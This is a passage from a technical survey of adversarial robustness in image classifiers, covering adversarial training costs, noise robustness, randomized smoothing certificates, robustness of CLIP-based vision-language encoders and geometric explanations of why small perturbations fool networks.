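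The prediction that progress will be slow is more reliable than the exact ceiling. The largest training runs used in the fit took around 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate for 90% extends the curve by almost ten orders of magnitude. It also assumes one family of convolutional networks and one training method. Earlier jumps from new losses and new data suggest that a better method could follow a different curve.

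### Images that no longer show the original class

Invalid test images may account for part of the missing 10%. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack and showed the attacked versions to three members of their team and to GPT-4. They called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

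On average, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images that the network misclassified. If they had also correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the scaling law. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The match between the two 90% figures is weaker support than it looks. The human figure comes from three researchers, a small and unusual sample, and depends on an assumption about images they never rated. Some of the images were also inherently hard, since the network's clean accuracy implies that it would have misclassified 632 of the 2,629 even without an attack. The deceptive images are better evidence, because an 8/255 change aimed at an ordinary network rarely alters what people see, but an attack on a robust network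 often has to add features of the wrong class.

Robust networks do not necessarily see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently placed in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, compared with between 48.6% and 51.3% for each of the four classifiers in the study.

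The design explains much of that second result. Exactly one classifier in each pair agrees with a person's choice, so the average across the four must be 50%. The experiment could show only whether one classifier was more human-like than the others, and none was. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

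### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the average drop in clean accuracy in percentage points, first for models with a known baseline of the same architecture, then for all models against the best ordinary classifier of any kind.

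| Test | Loss against same architecture | Loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The first column better measures how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers often have stronger designs. It may still understate the loss for the newest models, which trained on millions of generated images that their ordinary counterparts lacked. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, a smaller gap than the average.

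Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each update with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their record network, which sorts small images into ten classes, took over 10²¹ operations to train, a few percent of the total for a language model with seven billion weights.

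In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave a simple model in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. It also has thousands of weak features, each only very slightly correlated with the label.

If each of 3,072 weak features has a mean of 0.054 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of their average predicts the label correctly 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.108 can reverse the weak features' correlation with the label, which lowers accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.108 is too small to turn +1 into −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19% in this setting.

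Researchers dispute whether photographs resemble this model. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard collections, including CIFAR-10, and found them several times larger than the usual attack limits, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must exist. It may still not be learnable from 50,000 training photographs, and the gains from extra data suggest that much of the difficulty is in learning it. In the matched pair from 2020, extra photographs raised clean accuracy by almost six points and robust accuracy by almost nine.

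Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2022) instead attributed the trade-off to the definition of robustness. Requiring the same answer everywhere within a fixed distance of an image is too strict if the true class can change within that distance, as sometimes seems to happen with the invalid images. They loosened this requirement. On RobustBench, their largest network has 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, while another with the same design and the same number of generated images has 88.54% and 64.20%. The new definition therefore slightly favoured clean accuracy but did not remove the trade-off.

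### Changes the training did not include

A network trained against one kind of perturbation may gain little against others. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply once the L∞ limit was slightly above the 0.3 used in training. The network also appeared to resist L2 perturbations of size up to 4.5 when attacked with PGD, but Lukas Schott and colleagues (2018) used a wider range of attacks and found it highly vulnerable to L2 perturbations. It was less robust than an undefended network when an attacker could alter only a few pixels.

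Accuracy scores measured under different distance norms are easy to confuse. Wei and colleagues report AutoAttack results at an L2 limit of 0.5, but perturbations within the usual L∞ limit can have an L2 norm more than three times as large, so these results are not directly comparable with those on the L∞ leaderboard.

Adversarially trained networks can also do worse than ordinary ones on natural disturbances such as fog. Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, which reproduces the leaderboard's documentation, gives results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training helps on average across the standard set of corruptions, which includes noise and blur.

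When a network is trained on several kinds of change at once, the goals can conflict. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared methods on CIFAR-100 under L∞ attacks and under attacks that shift an image's colours. One method had 25.5% accuracy under the L∞ attacks and 2.9% under the colour attacks, while another had 4.7% and 30.3%.

Their explanation concerns the length of the gradient. To tell classes apart, a network has to change its output by a certain amount along some useful direction. Suppose that direction has length 1, with a component of 0.6 along a colour change and 0.8 along everything else. A network that must ignore colour has to get the whole effect from the remaining component, so its gradient needs to be 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as long. A longer gradient makes the network easier to fool with small changes to individual pixels.

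Xie and colleagues' own method first identifies the type of attack, then passes the image through filters trained for that type. Its accuracy was 13.6% under L∞ attacks and 37.4% under colour attacks, a more even result, though the L∞ figure is barely half the best score. An attacker who targets the identification step might succeed more often than the tested attacks did.

### CLIP and vision-language models

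Many image systems now start from a large pretrained encoder. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, with matching pairs close together. It classifies an image by choosing the description whose embedding is most similar to the image's, so it needs no training on the particular classes. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes how vision-language models such as LLaVA connect an encoder like CLIP to a language model that writes captions or answers questions. An attack on the encoder can therefore corrupt the image information the language model receives. The survey also describes targeted adversarial images made with CLIP that also worked against other vision-language models.

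Pretraining on a vast range of images has not removed the weakness. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed CLIP's gradient towards prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom". The resulting images mean nothing to people, but they had a similarity of 0.6 to the prompt. Real photographs typically have a similarity of about 0.3 to a simple description, and noise about 0.25. The generated images varied along more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a scene. Using a meaningless string of letters as the prompt gave much the same result. The experiment did not measure robust accuracy.

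Adversarial training can be adapted to encoders. In 2024 Christian Schlarmann and colleagues retrained CLIP's image encoder φ so that attacked images kept the embeddings that the original encoder gave to the clean ones:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

This objective needs no labels. Because the embeddings of clean images stay nearly the same, the new encoder can replace the old one inside a vision-language model without retraining the language model. The new encoder made captioning and question answering considerably more robust but somewhat reduced performance on clean images.

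In 2025 Zeyu Wang and colleagues applied adversarial training from the start of CLIP's pretraining, and again when they trained a LLaVA-style model to follow instructions about images. They reported that robustness improved over earlier methods by about 20% on ImageNet classification and about 30% on captioning. The two gains are on different scales, because classification accuracy counts correct labels, while a captioning score measures how closely the output matches human-written captions. A captioning score can therefore fall when a caption is merely worded differently, and stay fairly high when one important object is wrong.

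## Error under random noise and guarantees built from it, 2016 to 2026

To measure robustness to random noise, a researcher adds noise to the test images, classifies them and counts the errors. This requires no search for adversarial inputs, so there is no risk that a weak attack has missed the worst case. From 2016 researchers used such counts to compare networks with people, then to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, and later to prove that no perturbation below a certain length can change a classifier's prediction.

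### Blur, noise and human observers

In 2016 Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam tested four ImageNet networks on images with blur, noise, reduced contrast or heavy compression. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. A year later they compared networks with human volunteers. The networks did at least as well as people on clean images but much worse on blurred or noisy ones, and their mistakes had little in common with people's.

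Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison in a laboratory with twelve kinds of degradation and three networks. People were more robust than the networks to nearly all of them. Networks trained on one kind of degradation beat people on that kind but gained little on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not help against uniform noise, although the two look alike to people.

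Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich (2019) turned such tests into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity s. For each corruption c, the score compares a model's error rates E with those of AlexNet:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

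The mean corruption error is the mean over all corruptions, times 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A standard ResNet-50 scored 76.7. Its clean error rate was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, so it made about 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones.

Scores have since improved a great deal. In 2020 Hendrycks and other colleagues lowered a ResNet-50's score to 53.6 by training it on heavily altered photographs. DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta released in 2023 after training it on 142 million unlabelled images, scored 28.2 with a linear classifier on top. Part of that gain comes from better general accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes on clean images also tends to make fewer on corrupted ones.

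### From an error rate to a distance

People find it unsurprising that a network fails on a very noisy image and startling that it fails on an adversarial one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that the two failures have the same source. Suppose an image lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes each value. The component of the noise towards the boundary is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The network makes an error when this component exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

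$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below t. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so at σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5. A network that fails on one in a hundred random changes of this length therefore has an adversarial example less than a twentieth of that distance away. In three dimensions the same noise would have a length of about 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. This is the √d law again, stated with an error rate instead of a typical distance.

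Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally or with added noise, and on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with decision boundaries farther from the images than the formula predicted from its errors in noise.

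Individual images follow the flat-boundary prediction less closely. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest image with that label would be at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, and an untargeted attack found an image with a different wrong label, indri, at 0.024.

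The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a limit that holds for any shape of error region. If a network misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. The networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit, so moving errors much further from noisy images would require fewer errors in noise. Even at σ = 0.6, the error rate must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest errors can be more than 5 away.

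The theorem applies to noisy images, and a clean photograph is not a typical noisy image. For clean images, the evidence is an approximate fit to a flat-boundary model. In that model, the error rate in noise and the distance to the boundary determine each other, so errors in noise could equally be called a consequence of nearby adversarial examples. The formula explains how both can be true of one network, but it does not explain why the boundary is so close.

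### Training on noise

Training on noisy inputs is much older than the study of adversarial examples. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, trace it to experiments in 1986 and 1988. Analyses in the 1990s explained its effect by expanding the loss for small noise. For a network f with a single output and a squared-error loss, the average over the noise is approximately

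$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla^2 f(x)$$

The second term penalises steep functions. The third, which was overlooked in early analyses, depends on how badly the network fits the example and vanishes when the fit is perfect. A less steep function usually has a decision boundary farther from the example, so training with noise should also give some protection against attacks.

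Goodfellow and colleagues had found almost no benefit from training MNIST networks on random changes of ±0.25 per pixel. The flat-boundary formula explains why. Such noise moves an image towards the boundary by only about 0.25, so a network can classify 99.9% of noisy copies correctly even if the boundary is less than 0.8 away. The one-step attack with the same per-pixel limit moves the image by 7.0, in a direction chosen to raise the loss. Training on noise therefore helps much only when the noise is far larger than the attack.

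Ford and colleagues used larger noise relative to the attacks they tested. For each image, they drew σ between zero and a maximum of 0.1 or 0.4. Noise training and adversarial training each improved robustness to both noise and attacks. Noise training increased the σ that a network tolerated more, while adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark, averaged over the five severities.

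| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 51.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% | 41.5% |

Learning to classify noisy images is also hard in itself. With noise of σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

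Some of the gains from noise training shrank when the noisy test images were compressed as JPEGs. When Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet test images in memory, noise training raised an Inception v3 network's accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the benchmark's published files, which store the corrupted images as JPEGs, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network scored 57% in memory and 10% on the files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The network had adapted to the precise statistics of the noise, much as Geirhos and colleagues had found.

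Training on a wider range of noise may reduce this problem. Yuan and colleagues replaced Gaussian training noise with alpha-stable noise, which produces occasional very large values. A parameter α sets how often they occur. Setting α = 2 gives Gaussian noise, and lower values give more extreme spikes. Networks trained with α near 1 performed better on spiky noise than networks trained on Gaussian noise, and about as well or better on clean and Gaussian-noise data. The experiments were small. The main MNIST network had three units per layer, and a set of heartbeat recordings had only 100 training examples.

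### High and low frequencies

The losses on fog and contrast in the table are too large to be due to chance. Dong Yin and colleagues, including two of Ford's co-authors, explained them in 2019 by breaking images down into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image, such as bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies describe differences between neighbouring pixels.

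In one experiment, researchers added one wave at a time to the test images, always at the same L2 length, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. Ordinary networks withstood only the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on noise or on adversarial examples withstood high frequencies much better but were more sensitive than ordinary networks to low ones. Random noise contains a lot of high-frequency energy, so these networks had learned to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb. Blur mainly removes fine detail, which fits the finding that adversarial training helps against several kinds of blur.

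Yin and colleagues also removed everything but the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, from ImageNet photographs. The images looked almost blank to people, yet a network trained on them classified more than half correctly. AutoAugment, a training method that applies many different alterations to the images, improved robustness across most corruptions, so the trade-off between frequencies was not inevitable.

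### Noise as a test for defences

Ford and colleagues proposed that anyone who publishes a defence should report its accuracy on noisy and otherwise corrupted images. Obfuscated gradients cannot distort this test, because it uses no gradients. They tested several ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the test would have exposed these defences without any adaptive attack.

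Testing with random noise works less well as a general measure of robustness, since a defence can pass and still be weak against attacks. Whisper's training, for example, helped it far more against white noise than against adversarial noise. A network can also fail the test and still resist small perturbations. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which changes random pixels, it classified 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attributed this to a trick that MNIST allows, in which the network rounds each pixel towards black or white, cancelling small changes but making the decision boundary far from flat.

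### Randomized smoothing

Errors in noise can also support a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took any classifier f and built a second one, g, which returns the answer that f gives most often on noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

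Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer of g. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst f consistent with the votes at x. Take the case of two classes and a perturbation δ. Of all the classifiers that give class A a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, the one that gives it the smallest share at x + δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. That smallest share is

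$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers class A's share from 90% to 61% in the worst case, so A still wins the vote. The worst-case share reaches one half at a length of 0.64. With two classes, the radius equals the distance that Ford and colleagues' formula gives for an error rate of 1 − p_A. Their formula uses a flat boundary to approximate a real network's. In Cohen and colleagues' proof, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the result holds for every f, however irregular its boundary. Earlier proofs of this kind, beginning with that of Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues, gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest that the vote shares alone can justify.

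The guarantee belongs to g, and f can remain as vulnerable as before. It also depends on probabilities that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use one minus this bound as the upper bound on p_B.
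4. Return the candidate and its radius if the lower bound is above one half. Otherwise abstain.

For the same share of votes, using more copies gives a larger certified radius. At σ = 0.5, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of about 0.897 and a radius of 0.63, while 90 votes out of 100 give a lower bound of only about 0.78 and a radius of about 0.38. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

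Prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies. The classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can still exploit abstention, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains instead of giving a wrong answer.

### ImageNet results and their cost

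Smoothing needs a base classifier that is accurate under heavy noise, and ordinary classifiers are not. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead uses two pretrained models: a diffusion model removes the noise from each noisy copy in one step, and a classifier then labels the result. The guarantee still holds because the two models together count as the base classifier.

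The denoised image can differ from the original, since the diffusion model has to estimate which part of its input is noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) adapted the classifier to these errors. They used gradient steps to find noise that makes the denoiser produce especially misleading images, and trained the classifier on those images. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test images that a smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated L2 radius.

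| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ResNet-50 (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser with a fine-tuned classifier | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| The same, trained on worst-case noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues used 100 ImageNet images, so each of their figures has a standard error of about four or five percentage points. The improvement since 2019 is clear, but the gap between the last two rows is much less certain. The radii are also small. A change of length 1.0 can alter 100 pixel values by about 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 values by about 8 each.

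A larger σ allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), a diffusion-based classifier with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and zero at 2.0. With σ = 1.0, the figures were 47.8% and 24.0%. The paper proves that σ can vary between images as long as it stays constant within the certified radius around each one. Its method uses a second smoothed classifier to pick σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. After fine-tuning, the method's certified accuracy was 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0, between those of the two fixed settings at both radii.

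The main practical obstacle is the number of passes through the network. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds. With 10,000 copies and a newer graphics card, Sun and colleagues still needed 14 seconds to certify a small CIFAR-10 image using standard smoothing, and almost 23 seconds using their own method.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of those passes. The method replaces the network's feature layers with a linear approximation around the image, calculates how the noise would spread the logits, and samples from an approximate distribution of the class probabilities. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4, it was up to 494 times as fast as standard smoothing. The paper presents the result as a formal guarantee, but its confidence bound covers the sampling from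 the approximate distribution and does not itself cover the approximation error. The linear approximation, which standard smoothing does not need, is most accurate for small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image.

### The barrier for L∞

Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness within an L2 distance, whereas most adversarial training targets an L∞ limit. Covering an L∞ limit of ε requires a certified L2 radius of ε√d, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. At a radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned method had a certified accuracy of 8.83%. The best adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, about 65 percentage points higher. The first figure is a proved lower bound and the second is an upper bound from attacks, so the accuracy lost by requiring a proof is unknown.

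For ImageNet, the usual limit of 4/255 requires an L2 radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table. Even if 99% of noisy copies received the same label, σ would need to be about 2.6, more than 2.5 times the range from black to white.

In 2020 Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise distribution that certifies an L∞ radius ε for every base classifier needs a variance proportional to dε² in almost every pixel, where d is the input dimension. As d grows, the noise eventually obscures the image. Greg Yang and colleagues, and Aounon Kumar and colleagues, reached similar conclusions the same year. These results apply to methods that treat the base classifier as a black box, so a method that also uses the classifier's internal structure might do better.

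Higher resolution is less harmful than the formula alone suggests. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture stays recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of the noise, so σ can grow with the resolution. Tanay and Griffin found the same redundancy among neighbouring pixels in enlarged MNIST digits.

### Bounds on average error

Randomized smoothing certifies one image at a time. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, instead bounded the average error of a classifier that adds noise once and returns whatever answer results. A perturbation δ shifts the distribution of noisy inputs, and the probability of any particular answer can change by at most

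$$2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1$$

With noise of σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the classifier's average accuracy by at most 38 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report a clean accuracy above 82% and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against L2 perturbations of length 0.5. Cohen and colleagues' method certified 43% at that radius, with a separate guarantee for each image.

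Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use the word "robustness" for a bound that involves no attacker. They add Gaussian noise to a whole test set many times, measure the mean squared error each time, and look for the smallest θ that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\text{MSE}_\varepsilon \le \theta\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With α = 0.05, the error stays at or below θ in 95% of noise draws. For classifiers, they replace the squared error with the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct label. They then divide θ by the error without noise and plot the ratio against σ. On five small data sets, the curves rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off.

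For an MNIST network with noise on every pixel, θ reached twice the original error at σ = 0.15, with σ measured in units of each feature's standard deviation. For a network that predicts heart disease, θ had not quite doubled at σ = 1. Levene and Harris rank MNIST as the least robust of the five, but the ranking depends heavily on each network's original error, which was 0.014 for MNIST and 0.106 for heart disease. Even after doubling, the MNIST network's error was only 0.028, far below the heart disease network's original error.

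Their method needs only the network's outputs, and they note that it could also apply to noise in hidden layers. It suits a sensor whose noise is known and random. It does not protect against perturbations chosen by an attacker, because a change that almost never occurs by chance has almost no effect on θ.

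## Explanations of why small perturbations work, 2018 to 2026

Neither the linear argument nor the √d law explains why ordinary training leaves the decision boundary so close to the data. From 2018, researchers looked for the cause in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, the training data and the design of the networks. In 2026, another explanation was based on measurements of how much of image space a network assigns to each class.

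### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues invented a task with a known input distribution, because the distribution of photographs is unknown. Every input is a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network must decide which sphere the point is on. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A gradient search that never left the sphere still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

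Such rare errors can be close to almost everything because of where the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies. Each coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere in n dimensions is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around any equator. Suppose the errors fill a cap around one pole and make up 1% of the surface. In 500 dimensions the cap must reach down to a height of 2.33/√500, or 0.10, above the equator, and a typical point is about that far from it. A cap is the arrangement that keeps errors furthest away on average, so for any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

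$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For an error rate of one in 10 million, this limit is 0.23, not much more than the 0.18 that Gilmer and colleagues measured. Ford and colleagues later used the same kind of inequality for noisy images.

A second network, whose hidden units square their inputs, shows how a model can be accurate and still have such errors. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 directions, and it makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. Training on 50 million points produced a network with no errors. After training on one million, at least 325 of the coefficients were outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was below one in 10 billion. The output for a random point depends on all the coefficients, so those that are too high offset those that are too low, but an adversary can cause an error by moving the point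 along only the directions whose coefficients are out of range.

The spheres are a poor model of real images, as a test on MNIST showed. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors can lie far away. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of digits, and its nearest errors were at 1.3, much closer than geometry and a small error rate require.

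### Concentration of measure and real photographs

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the geometric argument to classifiers that make no mistakes at all. It relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of almost every point in certain high-dimensional spaces to lie close to any set that is not very small. Suppose that a classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to a class, and that no image of this class is more than U times as probable as it would be if all images were equally likely. As Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the theorem, the share of the class that is misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another class is at least

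$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If the class were spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1 and a perturbation of length 1 would be enough for more than 99% of its images. On CIFAR-10, that length is a change of less than five brightness levels per value.

Real classes are nothing like that. If a class used only half of the range of each of the 3,072 values, U would be at least 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached 26, which is more than the typical distance between two images of pure noise. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how compact real classes are by fitting a box around each one, aligned with the directions in which its images vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average side of the box was about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and about 0.05 at 96 × 96. The method may account for part of the drop,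 because the larger images have almost as many dimensions as there were images per class, and most of those images were altered copies of a few hundred originals. Even with an average side of 0.45, the theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations of realistic size.

The proof that adversarial examples are inevitable does not apply to compact classes, but compactness does not make a robust classifier easy to find. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies an exponentially small volume, and that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

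### Whether people escape the limit

Human vision is the usual counterexample to claims that adversarial vulnerability is inevitable. Trusov and colleagues argue that because adversarial perturbations do not affect people, some function must map images to the right labels despite the perturbations, and a large enough network could approximate it.

Perturbations designed to fool networks can also affect human judgment. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled a group of ImageNet networks, then flashed the altered images to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second and had them choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The volunteers made more mistakes than when the same perturbation was added upside down, so the specific pattern mattered and not just the loss of image quality. However, the changes were as large as 32 brightness levels, and the volunteers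 had almost no time to look.

In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested people without the time limit used in earlier work. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph, each pushed towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph contained no cat. People agreed with the networks' choice more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels.

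People therefore share some of the networks' sensitivity. But they show only a slight preference between two pictures of flowers, whereas a change of this kind makes an ordinary network call one of them a cat. The human case is still evidence against inevitability, although weaker evidence than Trusov and colleagues suggest.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

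$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. The thousands of weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model are non-robust because a tiny shift could reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

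Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such patterns:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Take a training image, for example a dog, and choose another class for it, for example cat.
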